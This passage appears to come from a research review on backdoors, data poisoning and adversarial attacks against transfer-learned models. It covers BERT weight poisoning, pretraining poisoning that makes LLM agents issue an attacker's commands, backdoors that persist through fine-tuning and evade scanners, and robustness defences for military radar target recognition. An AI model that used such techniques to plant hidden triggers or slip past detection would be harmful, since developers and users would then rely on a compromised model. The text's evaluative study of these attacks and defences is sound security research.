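The face model lost more than five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but a developer without an untampered copy would have had nothing to compare it with. The attacker needed at most 50 pictures of the target class. With a single picture, the attack's average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces.

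In the face model, this backdoor sat in the 14th of 16 layers, and its success rate fell to zero when the developer retrained any earlier layer. However, ordinary accuracy also fell as the developer retrained more layers on the same small dataset. Developers face the same dilemma with attacks that only study the public model.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, extended the research to brain scans and heart recordings, where labelled data is also scarce. In tests on these and on faces, the trigger worked 91.3% to 100% of the time. On inputs without the trigger, the tampered models' accuracy was at most 3.1% lower than that of untampered models. The researchers assumed the attacker knew which layers the developer would freeze but had no access to the original training data.

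### Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning

Even retraining every layer does not reliably remove the effects of tampering. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tampered with the weights of BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to new tasks, and then fine-tuned all the weights on clean text. The triggers were rare strings of letters. Because such strings seldom appear in a developer's data, fine-tuning hardly changes the weights that represent them.

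In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the trigger changed every negative classification to positive. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model. The attack was much less successful on spam, perhaps because the spam emails contained such obvious clues. It got about 58% of them past the filter and barely changed the filter's ordinary performance. A cruder version got 97% past, but damaged the filter so badly that any test would have shown it.

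The developer could also weaken the attack by training with larger steps, which cut its success on film reviews from 100% to 65% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points.

More recent results suggest that persistence depends largely on whether the attacker planned for fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), simple backdoors in language models kept less than 30% of their effect after fine-tuning on different tasks, and often none in the larger models. A backdoor designed to persist kept 99% to 100%. Freezing some of the weights, which developers do to preserve a model's earlier skills, preserved the backdoor too. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and the model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, almost the same as an untampered model's.

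In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) ran the image experiments closest to military use. They tampered with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise 45 types of aerial scene. The trigger had almost no effect before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it made the model classify images as "parking lot" 87% of the time, compared with about 2% for the 2019 attack by Yao and colleagues. Full fine-tuning was an effective defence against that earlier attack but did not stop this one.

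The attacker still has to guess the developer's task. In these tests, the attacker had pictures of the same kind as the developer's and knew that "parking lot" would be one of the classes. When Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor for photographs of house numbers and the developer fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits instead, the backdoor worked 0.04% of the time. To sabotage a tank detector this way, an attacker would need to know roughly what it would be trained to detect and with what kind of sensor.

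### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker who can't alter a model's weights may still be able to publish material on the web that its developers later collect for training. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to supply a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

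At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that so few documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the additional training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

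Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this, with a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text of three language models, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. For 92.7% of requests containing the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

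The 92.7% figure counts the attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works, which makes it look more reliable than it is on any single attempt. If every request carried the same risk, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. Such a rate may suit an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it is less useful against a weapon that the attacker needs to fool at a particular moment.

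Hu and colleagues also reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 of the 100 billion word fragments in the training text, and the attack still worked occasionally. That amount is close to the total length of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Both studies concern language models, so their figures can't be applied directly to models that recognise vehicles in images.

### Access compared with studying a public model

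An attacker needs only a copy of a public model to study it. To plant a backdoor, the attacker must be able to change a model or dataset before developers download it or train on it.

Swapping a tampered model into a public collection may not be very difficult. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models, and found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code that lets users check that nobody has altered a file. One popular model did not match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned this. Digital signatures would make it harder to swap a file, but a signature only confirms who published the model. It gives no protection if the publisher is malicious or trained the model on poisoned data.

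A backdoor requires more access to the model, but it is more convenient for the attacker. Matching another picture's features normally requires a new calculation for each picture, while a backdoor trigger works on many pictures with no calculation at the time of use. One tampered model can also pass its backdoor to every downstream model that developers build from it. However, the tampered file remains as evidence, and a defender can examine it long before anyone uses the trigger.

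### Triggers on real objects

A trigger on a vehicle has to work from different distances and angles. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their model for American signs labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. But this was one photograph, tested before they adapted the model to Swedish signs. For the Swedish test, they added the square trigger to existing pictures. Yao and colleagues always placed their trigger in the bottom right corner of the image, wherever the object was. Jin and colleagues' trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, so an opponent could not simply paint it on a tank and would have to interfere with the camera or its images.

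In the experiment closest to a weapon, *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted backdoors in pre-trained vision-language-action models, which control robots. Models of this type did poorly in changed scenes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. After users had fine-tuned the tampered models on clean data, the backdoors worked 95.3% of the time on simulated LIBERO tasks and 79.8% on tasks with real robots. An earlier method's backdoors worked 31.7% and 36.6% of the time. The tampered models succeeded at 95.0% of normal tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models.

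In all these experiments, researchers attacked models that they controlled. The results show that a backdoor can pass through transfer learning, but not that anyone has planted one in a weapon. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on backdoors, which it calls Trojans, from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat as real and lists defence systems among those at risk, but its executive summary names no weapon in which anyone has found a backdoor.

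### Detection and removal

The IARPA programme explored two main ways of finding a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. It takes far more computation, but was arguably the more successful in the programme's tests. A technique that works on images often fails on text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search.

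Some language model scanners let the model generate text freely and look for traces of the poisoned text it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 samples had anything to do with it.

A search can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The model can then fail by accident when the background changes, and an opponent who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor.

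Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. A common method is pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that are least active on clean pictures, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Jin and colleagues tried it on their aerial scene model:

| Treatment | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 92.2% | 60.5% |
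| Fine-tuning, then pruning | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuning, pruning, then more fine-tuning | 92.4% | 47.6% |

Pruning after fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but ruined the model. Extra training repaired the model but also brought back much of the backdoor. Another method cut the backdoor's success rate to below 4%, but the rate rose again after fine-tuning on clean data, to 47% in the worst case. A developer who adapts a cleaned model after testing it therefore needs to test it again.

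A defence can also look better than it is when tested against an attacker who did not expect it. Wang, Nepal and colleagues tested a filter that detects unusual inputs by trying to reconstruct them. It stopped every attack on their face model when the attacker had not prepared for it, but the backdoor worked 95.4% of the time when the attacker had.

CLIP-Inspector, a specialised scanner, did much better. It flagged all five of the tampered CLIP models that Jin and colleagues gave it, and its repairs cut the backdoor's success to about 2% while keeping ordinary accuracy at 95%. But it works only on CLIP. Jin and colleagues also tried two general scanners on ten tampered models of another type. One scanner missed all ten, and the other flagged only one, without listing the class the attacker had targeted among its top five suspects. For an army that uses a different type of model, a scan that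 finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean.

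## Experiments on making fine-tuned models robust

A pre-trained model has weaknesses an attacker can exploit even if no one has tampered with it, and fine-tuning can add more. Researchers have tried to make fine-tuned models harder to fool by changing their pre-training, their fine-tuning, or both. The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows in each test.

### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

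Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tested their models during fine-tuning, every 50 training steps at first. They started from an image model pre-trained on 14 million pictures and produced 231 fine-tuned models, using seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets. None of the methods included a defence. They attacked the models using projected gradient descent with a very small budget of 1/255 per pixel.

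On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects in 256 classes, most methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues think that the model first improves both kinds of accuracy by learning to apply its pre-trained features to the new task. They think it then gains its last few points of ordinary accuracy from non-robust features, which a small change to the image can make misleading. The trade-off was sharper for 200 species of bird than for the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10, so it could also be sharp for similar types of tank.

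To test the effect of accidental change rather than attack, the researchers trained models on one style of picture, such as sketches, and tested them on others, such as photographs and paintings. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy, then levelled off and later declined slightly. A developer who checks a detector only on pictures from a new region could therefore see steady results while its resistance to attack falls by more than half. Stopping fine-tuning early would preserve more resistance, but even at the peak on Caltech-256, the models were wrong on about three in four attacked pictures.

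### Comparing fine-tuning methods

Li and colleagues recorded the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack that each method reached during training. They scored each method by the area under the curve through those combinations, so a higher score is better.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Only the fixed offsets in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
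| Compacter | Small added layers in compressed form | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | Factors that rescale internal signals | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Small additions to existing weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | Small added layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Frozen features | Only the last layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

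BitFit came first or second on every dataset. The paper says Compacter scored 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, but by these scores it was 24% above average there and 57.5% above average on the dogs dataset.

Frozen features did worst on pictures in unfamiliar styles, at 61% on average, and full fine-tuning did best, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on average in their tests of changed conditions. Their explanation, that freezing helps only if the pre-trained features suit the new pictures, might account for the difference. Li and colleagues also used each model's highest score during training, which would hide any later damage from full fine-tuning.

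### Does updating more weights make a model use weaker features?

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that full fine-tuning makes models more vulnerable. In their simplified model, each picture has d weak features. Each feature averages +η for one class and −η for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The pre-trained classifier gives every feature a weight of 1/d and adds them up, and the sign of the total decides the class. Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to the weights of k features. They calculate that 99% accuracy then requires

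η ≥ 2.33 / √(d + k).

With 10,000 features and no fine-tuning, η must be at least 0.0233. If fine-tuning updates every weight, k equals d, and the minimum falls to 0.0165. The model could then reach the same accuracy with weaker features, which an attacker can reverse with smaller changes.

However, this calculation treats the k updated features as new features that vary independently of the old ones. Giving a feature more weight adds no new information. If fine-tuning doubles every weight, it doubles the total for every picture, so the sign never changes and the classifier is the same as before. An updated feature has twice the weight and so contributes four times the variance, which makes the correct condition

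η ≥ 2.33 √(d + 3k) / (d + k).

This gives a minimum of 2.33/√d when k is 0 or d, and at most about 6% more in between. The simplified model therefore gives no reason to think that updating more weights lets a classifier use weaker features.

The measurements don't depend on this argument. They also don't suggest a simple rule linking the number of weights trained to how well a method performs. BitFit and frozen features each trained less than 0.2% of the weights, but BitFit was among the best methods and frozen features among the worst.

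### Adversarial training and its cost

The most established defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. It looks for the weights θ that

minimise the average of [maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S].

The inner maximisation is the attack defined at the start, and the developer has to repeat it throughout training because the model keeps changing. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that fine-tuning this way requires about ten times the normal computation when each attack takes ten steps.

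In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without adversarial training, using white-box attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network, from Mądry and colleagues, classified 87.25% of normal pictures and 46% of attacked pictures correctly. An ordinary network classified 95.01% of normal pictures correctly but got every attacked picture wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 22.76% but lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 78.84% to 59.87%.

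Adversarial training also works poorly with small datasets, according to Shafahi and colleagues, so a developer who uses transfer learning because they lack data may not have enough for adversarial training either.

### Starting from a robust pre-trained model

One solution is to do adversarial training once, on a large general dataset, and reuse the trained model. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by freezing its features and training a new last layer on normal pictures.

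| Pre-training data and new task | Pre-training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, attack of 8/255 | Ordinary | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, attack of 8/255 | Adversarial | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10, attack of 5/255 | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10, attack of 5/255 | Adversarial | 88.33% | 22.66% |
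| ImageNet to CIFAR-100, attack of 5/255 | Ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100, attack of 5/255 | Adversarial | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Some of the benefit therefore survived without adversarial training on the new task. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from the start did much better under attack, at 53.11%. But with very few pictures per class, frozen robust features did better than adversarial training on the new task, both on normal pictures and under attack. This is the most encouraging result for a military developer with little data. Training with frozen features also took about a third as long as adversarial fine-tuning.

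Retraining the whole CIFAR-100 model on normal CIFAR-10 pictures with almost no restraint raised ordinary accuracy to 89.07% but reduced accuracy under attack to 0.61%. The researchers then added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust original. With a suitable penalty, the model reached 79.35% on normal pictures and 17.61% under attack. Its ordinary accuracy was about seven points higher than with frozen features, and its resistance to attack was nearly the same. *CARTL* (2021) describes a simpler compromise in which only the last few layers are retrained.

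*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that models that resisted attack better on ImageNet generally also did so after a developer trained a new last layer for another task. A developer could use ImageNet results to choose between public models, but the chosen model might still resist attack poorly on the new task. The robust model that Nern and colleagues adapted with frozen features lost all its resistance on small pictures of clothes.

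Robust pre-training can also help with normal pictures. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found that adversarially trained models adapted to new tasks better than ordinary ones, and Salman and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year. In the table above, however, robust models had lower ordinary accuracy. The size of the attacks used in pre-training may explain part of this disagreement. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) suggests that smaller attacks give a better balance.

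### Adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary models

Nearly all widely used public models were pre-trained in the ordinary way. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial fine-tuning can make such models robust. They used six pre-trained models and five small datasets, including one that covers 100 aircraft variants.

Fine-tuning on attacked pictures often failed completely. With an attack budget of 4/255, a ConvNeXt network fine-tuned to recognize aircraft reached only 7.6% accuracy on normal pictures. The attacks had delayed the network in learning the task itself. With the same budget, another network took about 10 passes through the training data to start learning Caltech-256, but more than 30 of the 50 available passes to start learning the aircraft.

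Ngnawé and colleagues therefore introduced the attacks gradually. The model trains on normal pictures for 12 passes, then on attacks that strengthen steadily until pass 37, and then on full-strength attacks until the end. These are the ConvNeXt results on aircraft:

| Pre-training | Attacks during fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full strength throughout | 7.6% | 4.5% |
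| Ordinary | Gradual | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial | Full strength throughout | 78.3% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial | Gradual | 80.2% | 49.7% |

Introducing the attacks gradually greatly improved the ordinary model, but the robust model was 24 points more accurate under attack, with almost the same accuracy on normal pictures. The gradual schedule made the robust model less accurate under attack, probably because starting with normal pictures reduced the resistance it already had.

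*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 1,440 training configurations with 40 pre-trained models and reaches a partly different conclusion. Robust pre-training was clearly best when the developer trained only the last layer or made only five passes through the data. With 50 passes and full fine-tuning, models with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best. That study tuned the training settings for each configuration, and its main measure combines performance on normal pictures, on pictures with noise or blur, and under several kinds of attack, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues measured resistance only to the kind of attack they had trained against. Both studies support starting from a robust model when computing power is limited.

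### Training a model that differs from the public one

A defence that needs less computation is to make the downstream model differ from the public one, so that attacks prepared on the public model no longer work. Wang and colleagues (2018) did this by pushing the downstream model's features away from the public model's. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) went further by starting from random weights instead of the pre-trained ones. The network learns the new task while also imitating the public model's features on the new pictures. To keep the imitation from becoming too close, training randomly drops some features and averages the weights from many points in the run.

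They attacked the models using only the public original model, with a variant of the Rezaei and Liu attack that alters ordinary pictures. The table gives averages over five tasks, including classifying dog breeds, birds and indoor scenes. An attack succeeds if the model misclassifies a picture it had classified correctly before the alteration.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
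| Frozen features | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| DELTA, fine-tuning that keeps features close to the original | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| DELTA with adversarial training | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Training from random weights without transfer | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Renofeation was nearly as hard to attack as a network trained without transfer from the public model, and far more accurate. With a third of the training data (about 7 to 33 pictures per class), it still averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for DELTA and 39.2% without transfer.

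The attack behind these figures could change each pixel by up to 40% of its range, enough to make a direct attack on almost any undefended network easy. Its success rate was low because the attacker had prepared for the wrong network, so the result doesn't show that Renofeation can withstand large changes. Adversarial training looks weak in this table for a similar reason, since it prepares a model for attacks on its own weights, which nobody tried here.

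### Protecting public encoders

Many developers now start from an encoder, a network that has learned general features from unlabelled pictures. AdvEncoder, described earlier, attacks models built this way with a single pattern that works on many pictures and tasks. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first tested 19 simple defences that alter each picture before classification, such as by adding noise or blur. Even with these defences at their strongest settings, AdvEncoder changed the model's answer more than 40% of the time, and mild artificial fog or snow lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by more than 50%.

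Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first stage uses adversarial fine-tuning, with very small steps for the encoder and larger ones for the new classifier. To preserve what the encoder has learned, a penalty keeps the distances between the features of different pictures about the same with and without an attack. The second stage identifies the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness and trains only those on normal pictures to recover ordinary accuracy.

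*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents a newer alternative, ZePAD, which combines three networks. Two are public encoders that have been adversarially fine-tuned, and the developer trains the third on normal pictures from the new task. ZePAD takes a vote of the three, giving more weight to the more confident networks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is ordinary accuracy and the second is accuracy under AdvEncoder's attack. All the public encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet. The Gen-AF results are averages over ten encoders, and the others are averages over eleven.

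| New task | Without defence | Gen-AF | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 70.1% / 14.2% | 99.6% / 95.3% | 94.3% / 70.1% |
| Ten kinds of animal | 66.0% / 43.0% | 89.4% / 78.3% | 98.0% / 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.7% / 14.9% | 74.3% / 62.9% | 93.2% / 73.4% |
| STL-10, animals and vehicles | 63.7% / 36.0% | 67.2% / 56.9% | 80.6% / 71.0% |

Lei and colleagues tested the undefended models and ZePAD, while Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF, so small differences between their results mean little. Defences usually lower ordinary accuracy, but here it rose, probably because both methods adapt to the new pictures more thoroughly than the undefended models did. However, when the encoder had already been trained on the same dataset as the new task, Gen-AF lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 93% to 85%.

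One encoder's ordinary accuracy was 62.81% without Gen-AF and 68.69% with it. Lei and colleagues claim that Gen-AF cuts accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the 81.99% figure comes from another encoder with different pre-training data.

Much of ZePAD's protection seems to come from adding networks that the attacker hasn't studied. In one test on the animal pictures, an undefended model was right 35.5% of the time under attack. Combining three networks without adversarial training raised this to 59.4%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 74.7%.

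Zhou and colleagues also tested Gen-AF against a visible patch, which is closer to something an opponent could attach to a vehicle. When they combined Gen-AF with altering each picture before classification, the model correctly identified more than 90% of the patched traffic signs. Gen-AF also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in the encoder from 98.6% to 3.2% on traffic signs, but only to 30.7% on house numbers.

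### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can appear to work because the attack was badly suited to it. Shafahi and colleagues found a clear example when they added layers on top of frozen features from an ordinary ImageNet model. Accuracy under attack was 0% with no added layers and 6.61% with five, although the model had not been trained to resist attacks.

The researchers suspected that the attack no longer had a useful gradient to follow. Projected gradient descent follows changes in the loss, and the loss is almost flat when a model is nearly certain of the right answer. If the score for the correct class is 30 points above the others, the loss changes with the pixels only about e⁻³⁰ times as fast as the scores do, or roughly one part in ten trillion. An attack that worked directly on the scores brought accuracy back to 0%. The models built on robust features remained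 resistant to both attacks.

Shafahi and colleagues note that stronger attacks later defeated many published defences, but not adversarial training. The usual way to avoid testing a defence against attacks that are too weak is to let the tester see the whole system and design an attack for it. For Renofeation, a tester could attack the finished network directly, or follow the published recipe on similar pictures and use the result as a substitute, but Chin and colleagues tried neither approach.

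Gen-AF needs a similar test because its published algorithm prepares the attacked training pictures only once, before training begins. This helps make it fast, at about 21 seconds per pass through the data compared with 61 for a standard form of adversarial fine-tuning. But the model may learn to handle those particular alterations and still fail against new ones that target its final weights.

An informed attacker could exploit ZePAD's voting rule by targeting the unprotected network. A network whose highest class probability is m gets a voting weight proportional to m·e^(3(m − 0.5)). Suppose an attacker makes the unprotected network almost certain that a tank is a truck, while the two protected networks each give "tank" a probability of 0.6. The unprotected network then has a voting weight of 4.48 and the others 0.81 each, so "truck" gets at least 73% of the vote. An attacker without access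 to the unprotected network's parameters would find this much harder.

Gen-AF's 95.3% on traffic signs isn't comparable with the 38.0% that Ngnawé and colleagues reached on aircraft, because the attackers knew different things. Gen-AF faced a fixed pattern prepared on another network, whereas the aircraft model faced alterations calculated for each picture using the model's own weights. The first test is a better guide if an opponent knows only which public model an army used, and the second is more relevant if the opponent might capture a weapon and extract its software.

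## Experiments on radar and aerial target recognition

Most experiments so far used everyday photographs, traffic signs or faces. Military recognition systems often work from radar images or aerial video. The published experiments on such images are the most relevant to weapon systems, although most use simulated vehicles, simulated attacks or both.

### Radar images and why real ones are scarce

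In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an antenna on a moving aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. Software combines the echoes from the whole flight path into one image, as if a much larger antenna had recorded them. The radar works at night and through cloud. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles send the pulses straight back, so a vehicle tends to appear as a cluster of bright spots. The pattern changes with the viewing angle, and when the turret turns or the crew adds a fuel barrel. People need special training to read these images, which makes automatic recognition attractive.

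A developer therefore needs images of each vehicle from many directions, in many configurations and on different kinds of ground. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) note that the developer may lack access to the vehicles, the radar or both. Imaging ten vehicles at every half degree around each one and from three heights takes 21,600 images, even with only one configuration per vehicle and one kind of ground.

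A simulator can produce these images from 3D models of the vehicles, the radar's settings and a description of the vehicles' materials, and every image comes with the right label. The developer trains a recognition model on the simulated images and hopes that what it learns carries over to real ones. Fine-tuning on a few real images would help, but for many targets there are none. Most of the experiments below therefore use no real images in training.

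### What the public datasets contain

Researchers usually test their models on MSTAR, a US military collection of real radar images from the 1990s. The standard test covers ten types of vehicle, including T-72 and T-62 tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train models on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test them on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

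High scores on this test can be misleading because both sets of images show the same individual vehicles, with the same equipment, in the same places. A model could learn to recognise the ground around a tank instead of the tank. Camus and colleagues tested how much a change of vehicle matters by training models on images that included only one of MSTAR's three T-72s. The models recognised that tank 93.4% of the time, but the other two T-72s only 71.6%. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. The vehicles' equipment differed slightly, but the radar and the measurement campaign were the same.

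The other main dataset, SAMPLE, pairs 1,345 real images with simulated ones. The simulations use 3D models of the actual vehicles, refined with notes and photographs from the measurements. Each real image was also shifted so that the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart. A system in use couldn't do this unless the vehicle had already been identified. The images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle and leave out the exact front, side and rear views, which may be the hardest.

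### The gap between simulated and real images

In 2021, Inkawhich and others trained classifiers only on SAMPLE's simulated images, and their best combination of methods averaged 91% accuracy on the real ones. Camus and colleagues tried the same methods in less favourable conditions. They took imperfect 3D models from the internet and ran them through MOCEM, a simulator that their company develops for the French defence ministry. The T-72 model lacked a fuel barrel and its turret pointed the wrong way, and the truck model was 40 centimetres too long.

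The method that had averaged 91% accuracy on SAMPLE was right only 20% of the time on MSTAR's real images, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers could not have noticed the problem during training, because the models learned the simulated images well.

A poor simulator could have caused this result, so Camus and colleagues also trained models on SAMPLE's own simulated images. They changed only the real test images, by undoing the alignment and adding T-72s and BMP-2s with different equipment. None of the methods then exceeded 49%. Much of the earlier success had therefore depended on how closely the simulated images matched the test images.

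They then recovered much of the lost accuracy on MSTAR. Each row of the table adds a method to those above it:

| Training on MOCEM images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 19.3% to 23.5% |
| Random shifts in the vehicle's position | 25.5% to 43.1% |
| Random background, noise, resolution and missing bright spots | 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 73.4% |
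| Averaging over ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3% |

The ranges in the first two rows depend on how bright the developer makes the simulated ground, and the right brightness is hard to know in advance. Domain randomisation removes the need to guess by varying the brightness and other conditions at random. It aims to make the simulated images varied enough to cover the conditions in real ones.

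Adversarial training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on test images that had not been adversarially altered. It usually lowers accuracy on such images, but here the test images came from a different source than the training images. Adversarial training may have stopped the network from relying on fine details that exist only in the simulator's output. Camus and colleagues did not test whether it also made the models harder to attack.

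Accuracy averaged 75% but varied widely between vehicles. The models recognised a self-propelled howitzer 96% of the time and a scout car 48% of the time. They correctly identified 77% of T-72s and 80% of BMP-2s, which was better than the models trained on real images did on unfamiliar vehicles of those types. However, the models trained on real images used an older network and none of the methods in the table, so this comparison doesn't show that simulated images are better for training than real ones.

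### Improving the simulation

Part of the gap comes from the simulator. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) compared MOCEM with Salsa, a newer simulator from the same company. MOCEM searches the 3D model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as plates and corners, and calculates their echoes from formulas. Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground. With the same 3D models and training method, accuracy on MSTAR was 80.6% with MOCEM images, 86.4% with Salsa images and 87.9% with both.

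The most common confusion was between the two tanks, with 20.4% of T-72 images labelled as T-62s. Counting both as a single "tank" class raises accuracy to 92.1%. The mistake would matter little to someone looking for any tank, but it could be serious if one army in the area used T-72s and another used T-62s.

The ground under a vehicle also affects its radar image, because pulses bounce between the two. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated ground. Accuracy on MSTAR was 77.9% without these bounces, 79.4% with perfectly flat ground and between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine kinds of rough ground. Training on all nine together gave 87%, so a developer doesn't have to know the ground in advance.

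As far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field, so MSTAR can't be used to test how well a model works on new ground. They used simulated images for that test instead. Models trained on one kind of ground lost 3.7 percentage points on average when the ground changed, and training on all nine kinds removed almost all of this loss.

The rise from 75% to 88% over these studies may slightly overstate the progress, because the team used the same real test images each time. In the 2026 study, for instance, they used MSTAR scores to help choose how finely Salsa traces rays. In 2025 they also reported similar results on a second set of real images that the people training the models had never seen, showing different vehicles and taken with a different radar. They gave no figures for that test, but the result makes it less likely that the methods work only on MSTAR.

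All these models received small images, each showing one vehicle of a known type. A weapon would also have to find the vehicle in a wider scene and reject objects that belong to none of its classes.

### Attacks prepared on simulated images

An opponent can also use simulation, and has the advantage of owning the vehicles. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, studied an attacker who has no access to the target model or to any real radar images. This scenario is more realistic than most earlier attacks on radar recognition, which used either the target model or its training data.

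The attacker trains a substitute model on SAMPLE's simulated images and calculates a harmful alteration for each one. The researchers then added that alteration to the matching real image and showed the result to eleven models trained on real images. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255 of its range. The table shows how often the target models were wrong on average, depending on how the attacker trained the substitute:

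| Substitute network | Real images | Simulated images | Simulated images and the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

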